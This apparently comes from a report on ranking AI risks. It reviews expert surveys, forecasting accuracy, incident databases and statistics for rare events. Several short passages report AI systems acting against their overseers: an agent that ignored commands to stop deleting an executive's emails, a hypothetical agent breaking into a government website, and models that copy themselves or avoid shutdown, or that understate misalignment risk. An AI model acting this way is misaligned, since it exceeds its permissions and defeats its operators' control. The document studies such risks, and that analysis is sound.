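This panellist's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 15%. The team averaged both figures across panellists. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable harm that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

Panellists did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no new measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

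The team invited 826 people from a database of experts and from panellists' own nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 panellists apparently nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks, so the response rate for that group is unknown. Panellists needed two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. Of those who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe, and only nine panellists worked for a frontier AI company. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts.

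Many of the panellists also co-wrote the paper. Its authors include Malcolm Murray, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and Stephen Casper, who have also co-written recent work on modelling AI risks and setting research priorities. Any agreement between the panel and that work is therefore not independent confirmation.

Of the 272 panellists, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. If the 58 who left mostly disagreed with the majority, opinions would have seemed to converge without anyone changing their mind. The results section of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives only final ratings, so readers can't see how far the severity ratings moved between rounds. Some panellists did reconsider, including one who wrote of raising a rating for governments' responsibility "after further reflection". But the survey form already contained each person's earlier answers, which saved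 effort and also made it easy to leave them unchanged. The team has published its data, so other researchers could look into this.

### How close the top risks are

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, with three other results from the same panel.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Named as one of three top concerns |
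|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | Not in top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 10% or less | Not in top five |

The fourth risk, power centralisation, is only 0.02 behind the leaders. It would have tied for first if panellists had moved an average of 2 percentage points from "severe" to "catastrophic" for that risk, which is a smaller difference than anyone can reliably estimate about the future of AI.

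The panel probably considers dangerous capabilities more likely than false information to end in catastrophe, even though the 95% intervals for the five risks' chances of catastrophe all overlap. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is larger than chance would easily produce. Dangerous capabilities are 8.7 percentage points ahead of false information, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 2 to 15 points. They are 4.9 points ahead of competitive dynamics, with an interval of about −2 to 12, so the order of those two is uncertain. Both intervals are rough because they were calculated as if the two sets of ratings were independent, but some people rated both risks. Comparing each person's own two answers would be more precise.

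The intervals also show only how much the average might change if the team had recruited different experts of the same kind. A panel whose members all make the same mistake can produce a narrow interval around a wrong number. The team therefore describes the probabilities as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies. This caution is missing from a headline finding on the project's website, in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The text below the headline does attribute the figure to the experts. The 18 figures also don't show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. If 18 independent risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, that chance would be 85%, but the team did not ask about it and thinks the outcomes are probably correlated.

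Ranking by the chance of catastrophe instead of mean severity changes the order. Competitive dynamics drops behind power centralisation. AI misalignment, where a system pursues goals that conflict with human ones, isn't in the top five by mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about 17%, well above that of false information. The two measures differ because risks with the same mean severity can have different chances of catastrophe. A risk certain to cause level 3 harm has a mean severity of 3, as does one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. On the panel's scale, the first might kill 50 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million.

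The order also depends on the scenario. With pragmatic mitigations, competitive dynamics falls to 7%. Environmental harm, which was outside the top five under business as usual, is at 12%, the same as dangerous capabilities. Only 34 panellists claimed expertise in environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

Officials deciding where new measures would do most good should look at how far each risk falls with mitigation, not at how much remains. The estimated chance of catastrophe drops by more than half for competitive dynamics and by about 44% for dangerous capabilities. The team warns that higher risks may fall further because they have more room to fall, but that doesn't explain why competitive dynamics, which started lower, fell by a larger proportion. However, the description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so panellists may have pictured very different policies. Someone who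 imagined an international agreement to slow the race would expect a larger drop than someone who imagined better testing.

The whole panel also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own fields. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by just over a quarter of the panel. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one, so the top risks were chosen more often than chance would predict, but the panel was far from a consensus. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question and 20th by severity.

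Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation rank high on every measure in the table. This is the firmest result about the order, but all four columns come from the same panel and share any biases it has.

### What the categories hide

The panel ranked categories rather than individual pathways. "Weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing a commercial chatbot. The pathogen and the fraudulent emails that give attackers access to hospital networks would both fall into this category, so the ranking can't distinguish between them.

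The categories also overlap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines weapons and cyberattacks as deliberate misuse by people, and dangerous capabilities as abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Its example of an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. If panellists had that example in mind when they rated both categories, two of the top three places partly reflect the same fear. Competitive dynamics is a different kind of category, because a race between developers does harm mostly by making other failures more likely. An official who added the three probabilities together would count some catastrophes two or three times.

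Panellists may also have imagined different pathways within the same category. One might have scored power centralisation high because of a possible dictatorship, and another because of a few companies' control over the economy. Despite their similar scores, they would probably want the official to do different things. Panellists may also have counted harm differently. One, discussing unequal performance across groups, asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients and may prevent them from getting a transplant. If the alternative is a blood test that their insurance might not cover, the extra harm from the formula is hard to determine.

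The scores are also hard to compare because panellists rated only their own fields, so a partly different group judged each risk. Of the panellists, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and 71 in false information. A category could rank higher because its specialists are more pessimistic, and the team accepts that people may be especially worried about the subject they study. Researchers could correct for this by asking everyone to rate a few of the same risks and measuring how severely each group tends to rate them.

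### Gaps in the severity scale

The five levels covered ten kinds of harm. Two of them are enough to show how much the scale could affect the result.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
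| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than a million deaths | $100 billion or more |

No level covers financial losses or property damage between $10 billion and $100 billion. In an early version, catastrophic losses began at $10 billion, but the team raised the threshold because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The team did not raise the top of level 4 to match, and decided against adding a sixth level because that would have made the survey harder to complete.

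The gap is awkward because it covers losses that panellists might have estimated. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and while not all of that involved AI, a panellist thinking about AI-enabled fraud could easily have had a figure of that size in mind. One panellist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year with practical measures. Panellists with such estimates had to round them up or down. If a panellist put a 10% chance on a loss in the gap, calling it catastrophic instead of severe would raise the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and the mean severity by 0.10, which is twice the difference between first and fifth place.

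Whether panellists added up losses over time also matters. Five years at $21 billion a year is about $105 billion, so a harm that is severe or in the gap each year might count as catastrophic over the full five years.

The levels are also hard to compare across kinds of harm. The scale treats $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths, which values a life at $100,000. US government agencies use figures above $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths would equal more than $10 trillion, over 100 times the scale's financial threshold. The team itself suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. A 20% chance of catastrophe may therefore mostly mean lost money for one risk and lost lives for another. The team chose the best scale it could find, and any scale that covers ten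 kinds of harm will involve doubtful comparisons.

### What another survey found

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, a second group of experts answered more specific questions for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, as did members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The median probability they gave for an AI-driven event killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

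Experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Cyberattacks are near the top in both surveys, but infrastructure errors are much more prominent in this one. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, because a failure in a power grid or a hospital system could kill 50 people but would rarely kill a million.

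The institute also asked about a much larger catastrophe, in which AI kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The answers depended on how fast AI improves by 2030. These are the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for the later dates, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The assumed pace of progress therefore affects the near-term figure more than almost any disagreement about a particular pathway would.

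The two studies are easiest to compare on financial damage, because both use a threshold of $100 billion. Experts in the 2026 survey gave a median 62% chance of a major event by 2050 and, if one happened, a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16% chance of an event from any source by 2031. The Delphi panel appears much more pessimistic. It put the chance of catastrophe by September 2030 at over 20% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though its death threshold is a million, compared with only 50 in the survey.

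Differences in definition could explain much of this. The Delphi panel could also count mass surveillance, the collapse of democracy or ecological damage as catastrophic, and could include losses that built up gradually, while the institute asked about an event. The Delphi averages are means, and the institute's are medians. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and a tenth puts it at 90%, the mean is 9.9% and the median is 1%. Working out how much of the gap is real disagreement would require the individual answers to comparable questions.

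The thresholds for deaths are too far apart to compare usefully. An expert could, without contradiction, give a 20% chance to the Delphi catastrophe and 0.1% to one that kills more than 10% of the world's population, or over 800 million people.

The institute's summary includes little about how much individual experts disagreed, but it gives some idea of how uncertain they were. For cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, the median forecast was $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. In the rapid case, experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be $93 billion or more. All these amounts fall into the gap in the Delphi scale. These forecasts are also among the few in either study that anyone can check against a published figure.

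### Earlier surveys and the limits of debate

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The researchers then estimated how likely it was that each of several scenarios was responsible, such as a superintelligent system taking control, a war made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse. Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely, had little confidence in their answers, and gave substantial probability to scenarios not on the list.

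Unlike the Delphi study, that survey had respondents assume a catastrophe had happened and divide the probability of having caused it among the scenarios, so evidence against one scenario made the others more likely. An expert who thought catastrophe nearly impossible could give the same answers as one who thought it nearly certain. The survey could therefore rank the scenarios without estimating the overall risk, but its results could not be used to compare any of them with hospital fraud.

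In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked experts to rate possible features of future AI by likelihood and impact. The experts were more confident about a world with many interacting AI systems than about one with a single very powerful agent, and they were especially concerned about alignment failures and systems that seek influence. Misalignment ranked lower in the 2025 Delphi study, but that panel looked only five years ahead and considered a much wider range of harms.

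Rosenberg and colleagues tested whether experts who disagree would converge if they had time to discuss their reasons. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) describes their adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. One group was worried about AI, and the other, mostly superforecasters, was sceptical. Both groups read and discussed the strongest arguments on each side, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds.

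The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' stayed near 0.1%, leaving the two groups about 200 times apart. They had studied each other's arguments at length, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The groups found some useful test questions, such as whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the answer to even the best of these questions could be expected to close only a small part of the gap.

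A larger part of the disagreement was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next several centuries, both groups put the chance of extremely bad outcomes from AI at around 30% to 40%. The sceptics seem to have accepted that such outcomes could come, but doubted that they would come by 2100. The groups also started from different assumptions about how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs, and a few more facts about current AI systems won't resolve that difference.

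In any ranking that includes loss of control, the choice of panel members and averaging method could move that pathway from the bottom of the list to the top without any new evidence. Suppose a panel of ten has six sceptics who put the probability at 0.1% and four worried members who put it at 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 8%. If two of the sceptics were replaced with worried members, the median would jump to 20% and the mean would rise to about 12%. It would be more honest to report the two groups' rankings separately.

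### Experts or forecasters

The MIT-led team chose domain experts because it thought general forecasters would not know enough to distinguish between 24 technical risks. It also acknowledged that experts may be less well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 20% chance may not happen about 20% of the time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while superforecasters' was 0.38%. But in the Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to an event that kills 50 people.

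The tournament's longer-term questions won't have answers for decades, but many of its short-term ones now do. Kučinskas and colleagues scored these in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

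Kučinskas and colleagues found no clear difference in short-term forecasting accuracy between people who thought the long-term risk of catastrophe was high and people who thought it was low. A good forecasting record is therefore a reason to trust someone's estimate of next year's cybercrime losses, but it doesn't yet help the official choose between a 20% and a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe.

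A sensible panel would probably use both experts and forecasters. Experts could describe the steps in a pathway and point out any that are technically unrealistic, and forecasters could then help estimate the probabilities. This would also separate choosing pathways from scoring them, so the specialists who propose a danger would not be the only people judging it.

### Language models as a panel

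Language models can produce estimates with much less human effort. In the Delphi survey, a panellist with eight risks had to produce 16 probability distributions and could face more than 200 further ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The team says finer categories would have overburdened the panel. A language model could work through hundreds of narrower pathways, which is the level of detail the official needs.

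There is limited evidence on how accurate language models would be. The model that Murray and colleagues used matched human experts much better on probabilities than on quantities, and human experts can also be wrong. On ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasts about real events, superforecasters were ahead of the best language model in October 2025, though the gap was shrinking. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that result may be out of date.

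A model can play many experts, but they will tend to share its mistakes. Suppose that each member of a panel has an error of typical size 1, and that any two members' errors have a correlation of *r*. The typical error of the average of *n* members is then:

√(*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging their estimates reduces the error to about 0.53 times that of a single estimate. For a thousand simulated experts with a correlation of 0.8, averaging reduces it only to about 0.89 times. These correlations are invented, but they show that adding more copies of a model can't remove errors that all the copies make. Giving one copy the role of a hacker and another the role of a regulator may help a little, if it leads them to consider different facts.

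Using AI to judge AI risk is also circular. The model was trained partly on the published opinions of the experts it is imitating, so its agreement with them may be little more than repetition. If it misjudges what newer AI systems can do, its estimates may be wrong for the most dangerous pathways. A developer that uses its own model to assess its own product could also choose the instructions that produce the most convenient answer. A misaligned model might have an incentive to give low estimates for misalignment, but the other problems matter even if the model is aligned.

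Human panels can also rely partly on AI. The Delphi team used language models to help summarise panellists' comments, and panellists read these summaries before revising their ratings. This was a reasonable way to handle thousands of words, and panellists could also read the original comments. But a summary that left out an unusual argument might have affected the final ranking.

For now, language models are probably most useful for suggesting pathways a panel has missed and pointing out contradictions in its answers. People can check that work directly, whereas they can't easily check a model's probability for a pathway that has never occurred.

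### Weighting experts by their record

The Delphi panel weighted everyone's ratings equally. Analysts can instead give more weight to people who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know or will soon learn. Roger Cooke developed the best-known version of this method, called the classical model. For each seed question, such as the number of ransomware attacks reported last year, experts give a low, a middle and a high value. They should see a 5% chance that the true answer is below the low value, a 50% chance that it is below the middle value, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value.

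Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would expect one true answer to fall below their low value, nine between their low and middle values, nine between their middle and high values, and one above their high value. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Analysts multiply it by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, because a range as wide as zero to a billion is rarely wrong but isn't useful.

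Suppose that three experts have equally narrow ranges and these results:

| Expert | Times the truth fell in each of the four ranges | Calibration score | Estimate for the pathogen pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 1% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 3% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 20% |

The true values fell outside Expert C's ranges half the time, instead of one time in ten, so performance weighting gives Expert C almost no weight. A simple average of the three experts' estimates puts the pathogen pathway at 8%, while the performance-weighted average is about 1.8%. If all three experts put another pathway with equally severe consequences at 4%, the pathogen pathway ranks above it with equal weights and below it with performance weights.

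In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke found that performance weights usually gave better answers than equal weights on questions they had held back from the scoring. This is good evidence for performance weighting in fields such as engineering and public health, where analysts can write many relevant seed questions. With few questions, luck affects the scores too much. Even a well-calibrated expert has about a 7% chance of being surprised on three or more questions out of ten.

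For AI, it is hard to find seed questions that resemble the pathways. Analysts could use forecasts of next year's cybercrime losses or benchmark results to weight experts on the fraudulent emails. But Expert C's poor record on ransomware is much weaker evidence about C's judgment on the pathogen, and C may be the only biologist on the panel. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates for risk models from domain experts, but seed questions would at least show which experts give ranges that are far too narrow.

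Researchers could also use seed questions to test language models, but only if the answers became known after the model's training ended. Otherwise the model may reproduce answers from its training data, and its score would not measure how well it forecasts.

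## How do scarce records and new systems limit a ranking?

Records of past incidents can show that a pathway is real, but they rarely show how likely it is. Databases of AI incidents mostly list harms that journalists noticed, and don't record how often the same systems did no harm. If a pathway has no recorded incidents, its rank may depend mainly on how long people have been looking for them. A new model can also differ so much from earlier ones that their incident records are a poor guide to how it will fail.

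### What a base rate needs

To calculate a base rate, analysts need to know how many similar cases there are and in how many of them the event happened. The official's 2% for hospital breaches came from 4 breaches among 200 comparable hospitals. If nobody had counted the hospitals, the official couldn't have known whether 4 breaches was a high rate, as it would be among 10 hospitals, or a low one, as it would be among 100,000.

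The AI Incident Database (AIID), a nonprofit archive of reported harms and near misses, supplies only part of this. Atherton (2026), who researches cases for the database, reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that it had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. The database added 148 entries between May and July, up from the 109 Atherton counted in the previous three months.

The number of entries does not equal the number of harms. Hoffmann (2025) points out in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of AIID records, that some entries combine several related events. A single entry from July covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Two delivery robots that hit bus shelters in Chicago two days apart have separate entries. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that it is still unsettled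 whether a repeated failure should count as one incident or many.

Other databases don't establish how many AI incidents have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that finds cases in news articles and lists about 17,629 incidents and hazards. That is more than ten times the AIID's total, but the two databases use different definitions, so the gap is weak evidence of how much harm AI does.

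The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity, so finding the same trend in both is not independent confirmation. The sorting is also uncertain. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts separately classified 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The strongest model matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications, but only after the team had improved the model's instructions using the same 10 incidents.

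None of these sources shows how many opportunities for harm there were. Suppose a database lists 20 incidents with tool A and 5 with tool B. If people used A 10 million times and B 100,000 times, A had 2 incidents per million uses and B had 50, so B ranks second by count but first by rate. To plan for next year, the official needs the rate and a forecast of use. If use of B grows to 1 million while use of A stays the same, the official should expect 50 incidents with B and 20 with A.

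The same gap makes trends hard to read. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that AIID incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the total for 2025 had passed the 2024 figure by October. If people's use of AI had doubled each year, incidents per use would have fallen by a quarter a year while the count rose. The OECD instead measures incidents as a share of AI news, and finds that this share has fallen even though incidents seem to be getting more attention. That isn't a rate of harm either, because a burst of stories about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if no system became safer.

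### Which incidents get recorded

The AIID depends on journalism, so it contains too many cases that attract attention or fit a current debate. Hoffmann warns that its mix of incidents may not match how often each kind really occurs. Fake videos of politicians are easy to notice and report, but a person wrongly denied welfare by an AI system may never learn that AI was involved. Harms that build up gradually, such as the effect of overreliance on AI in education, rarely appear as incidents. According to slides from the MIT project, published by the US standards agency NIST, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported.

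The interests of the people who compile the database also affect what it contains. When AI-generated media appeared around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases that foreign journalists had missed. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 new entries he classes as political influence, and for one of the scams. The table shows how the largest groups in the May to July batch would change without those 15 entries.

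| Group | New entries | Without Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 26 |
| Political influence | 25 | 11 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 19 |
| Robots, vehicles and other physical systems | 18 | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 | 12 |
| Privacy and reputation | 12 | 12 |

Political influence drops from second place to joint sixth, level with chatbot harms and with AI agents and cybersecurity. Atherton's search made the record more complete for Kosovo, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of frequency, as an official would by ranking the groups by size.

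Counts can still support a ranking if the gap between two groups is larger than any plausible difference in reporting. The same batch has 27 scams and 8 cases of harm by public bodies and other institutions. If both kinds of harm were equally likely to be recorded, scams would be more common. But institutional harms would be more common if they were less than about 30% as likely as scams to be recorded (8 ÷ 27), which seems quite possible.

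Mandatory reporting would help, but the laws that require it leave out many of the events analysts most need. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers harm that has happened, not near misses. California's law on advanced AI counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would not have met that condition, although the law separately covers some cases of a model deceiving its developer. No widely adopted system collects reports of AI near misses.

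### What a ranking made in July would miss

Even incidents that reach a database often arrive late. The AIID added Incidents 1471 to 1592 from May onwards. Of the 119 that have a date, 78 (66%) happened before May, a few of them years earlier. In February, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta AI alignment executive's emails and ignored her commands to stop. An official who consulted the AIID in April would not have found that case.

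An official who used the batch that closed at the end of July would also have had incomplete information. Atherton says several notable cases involving AI agents came too late to be included. These cases bear most directly on whether an agent might escape its operators' control. Figures for earlier years also change, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

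The delay can be longer when a developer is slow to disclose an incident. Suppose an agent breaks into a government website in June and its developer announces this in September. An official who ranks the pathways in July knows of no such case and may treat the pathway as speculative. By September, the official may already have spent the year's budget on something else.

Delays are especially harmful to a ranking when they differ between pathways. Suppose scams and break-ins by agents each cause 10 incidents in the spring. If 90% of the scams are public by July but only 20% of the break-ins, the official sees 9 scams and 2 break-ins. Dividing each count by the share that is usually public by then would give 10 for both. But this correction requires a history of delays for each pathway, which a new pathway doesn't have.

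Measured reporting delays can also be shorter than the true delays. The AI Incident Database publishes the time between each incident and its first report, but only for reported incidents. If half of all break-ins become public immediately and half after a year, every known break-in from last month will have had no delay. An analyst who relied on those cases would conclude that the month's record was complete when half of its break-ins were missing.

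### When there are no recorded events

An event that has never been recorded can still have a probability above zero. Suppose 300 comparable hospitals used an AI agent for a year and none had a serious breach. If each hospital independently had a 1% chance of a breach that year, the probability of no breaches would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher chance would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound.

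For *n* cases with no events, the bound is the probability *p* at which:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, *p* is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. This gives 1% for 300 cases and 3% for 100.

A ranking by upper bound puts the pathway with 100 cases first, however dangerous it really is. Suppose the true probability is 0.5% for the pathway with 300 cases and 0.01% for the one with 100. The first is 50 times more likely, but it still has about a 22% chance of producing no events in 300 cases. The official would then rank it second, only because more of its cases had been observed. An upper bound helps in deciding which pathway to monitor, since more observation will lower the bound or reveal an event, but it doesn't estimate how dangerous the pathway is.

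The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed any event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in which people reported 38% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. An organisation that relied only on its monitors might have missed many of the incidents that people reported. If hospitals notice only a third of breaches, a clean record from 300 hospitals is no stronger evidence than one from 100 hospitals with perfect detection, and the bound returns to 3%.

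Independence may be even harder to justify. If all 300 hospitals use the same model with the same settings, they may all be safe until attackers discover a flaw, and then all be exposed. In that case, the record is closer to one long trial than to 300 separate ones.

For rare catastrophes, no realistic amount of observation will be enough. In the official's first comparison, the pathogen ranked above the fraudulent emails if its probability exceeded about 1 in 33,000 a year. The official would need about 100,000 comparable years without an event to bring the upper bound down to that level.

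Analysts can instead combine the empty record with an estimate made beforehand. Suppose that experts think the closely watched pathway has a 2% chance of causing an incident and the other has a 0.1% chance, and that they give each opinion as much weight as 100 cases. The opinions then count as 2 events and 0.1 events, and the combined estimates are:

2 ÷ (100 + 300) = 0.5%

0.1 ÷ (100 + 100) = 0.05%

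The closely watched pathway now ranks first, which reverses the order by upper bound. The empty records lowered both estimates, but the order came from the experts' opinions. If the official publishes only the final percentages, readers may think the order came from data.

### Which past cases are comparable

A new model may be able to complete a step that earlier models could not, so a pathway that used to stop there can now continue. New tools can also make the same mistake more harmful. A chatbot that misunderstands "stop" may write another useless paragraph, while an agent with access to someone's inbox may keep deleting messages. A system that worked safely under close supervision may also fail when an organisation deploys it with less supervision.

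Accurate records of past harm can still be a poor guide to future harm. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is, because many recorded cases involve simple systems built for one purpose. That is a good reason to regulate simple systems too, but it doesn't show that more capable models will be no more dangerous. Simple systems have been in use longer, and the records can't include harms that only future models could cause.

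The official can allow for change by giving old cases less weight. If a deployment of last year's model counts as a tenth of a deployment of the new one, 300 old deployments without an incident count as 30, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 10%. The official still has to choose the weight, and may have little evidence for choosing a tenth rather than a half or a hundredth.

Analysts of cyberattacks are also losing the cases they need for comparison. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as attackers build it into their ordinary work. Public lists of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. Researchers may then be able to measure AI's effect only through uplift studies with recruited participants.

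Even with a good record, somebody has to decide which cases are similar enough to count. Outsiders nearly always know an AI system's purpose but seldom know exactly why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor's *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) therefore proposes starting with the purpose, such as translation, and using past incidents with the same purpose to suggest how the system worked and why it failed. When annotators tried this on 41 incidents, they marked about half of their classifications as "potential". The method is a sensible way to look for causes, but a class defined by purpose can combine systems that work very differently.

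The choice of reference class can reverse a ranking. Suppose a hospital is considering an agent that reads staff email and can fetch patient records. Suppose also that 5 of 1,000 hospitals with any kind of automated email tool had a serious leak (0.5%), as did 3 of 50 organisations whose agents could fetch records without approval (6%). If the chance of a breach through fraudulent email is 2%, the agent ranks below fraudulent email when the hospital uses the first rate and above it when the hospital uses the second.

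The second class is more like the hospital's own case, but it is small. With 3 leaks among 50 organisations, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 17%, so even this class doesn't determine the ranking. Narrowing it to hospitals using the same model might leave no cases. The hospital should choose its classes before looking at the results, so that it can't pick the one that supports the decision it already prefers. If several classes are reasonable, it should report the ranking under each.

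### Forecasting the number of incidents

Some forecasters have tried to predict how many incidents the AIID will record. They typically use Poisson regression, assuming that incidents are independent and that their expected number grows by a constant factor each year. A second model then divides the total among types of risk. On these assumptions, the AIID could record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, with the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and system failures. Over five years, that is annual growth of 43% to 62%.

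The evidence that such forecasts work is limited. When forecasters tested the method on 2022 to 2024, it did much better than a simple extension of the recent average in 2024, when the number of incidents jumped, but it did not do better in every year. They also used the errors from those years to set the uncertainty ranges, so the same years can't show whether the ranges are reliable. The growth can't continue for ever, because it should slow once most organisations that want AI have adopted it.

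These are forecasts of entries in a database, so they are useful for deciding how many people should process reports. They could be accurate and still be a poor guide to harm, because the count would rise if the AIID hired more researchers, even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same.

The count also measures almost none of the risk from severe events. Suppose a forecast correctly predicts 800 scams next year with an average loss of $10,000, for an expected loss of $8 million. A pathway with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million, but it will probably add nothing to the count. The number of incidents could even fall while the danger rises, if newer models make fewer everyday mistakes but can do much more damage when something goes wrong.

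### Looking for pathways nobody has listed

Official lists can leave out a pathway because nobody has thought of it. Tests of AI models have the same weakness, since testers look for the dangers they can imagine. People also tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

Analysts can use incident records to roughly estimate the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a database has 200 incidents and 12 types with a single incident each, the estimated chance is 6%. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the types, and it does not measure how severe a new type would be.

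*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find missing pathways and estimate their cost. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those known only to God. The aim is to imagine events in the third group before they happen. Writers invent detailed accounts of a catastrophe, and insurance underwriters, who are used to pricing risks, separately estimate its probability and cost.

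The idea comes partly from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks. One scenario describes a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, and specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers can use these details to work out which buildings and workers they cover nearby. Because the exercise mainly estimates the cost of an attack rather than its likelihood, it is a good precedent for estimating the severity of AI incidents but a weak one for estimating their probability, which is usually harder.

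Under the proposal, an agency would write one story at a time and send it to the underwriters. It would then combine their answers with estimates for real events, publish the result and repeat the process. Carpenter and colleagues want each story to include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and releases it on a subway. A developer who read the story might set up monitoring for the first suspicious request and a way to alert the security services.

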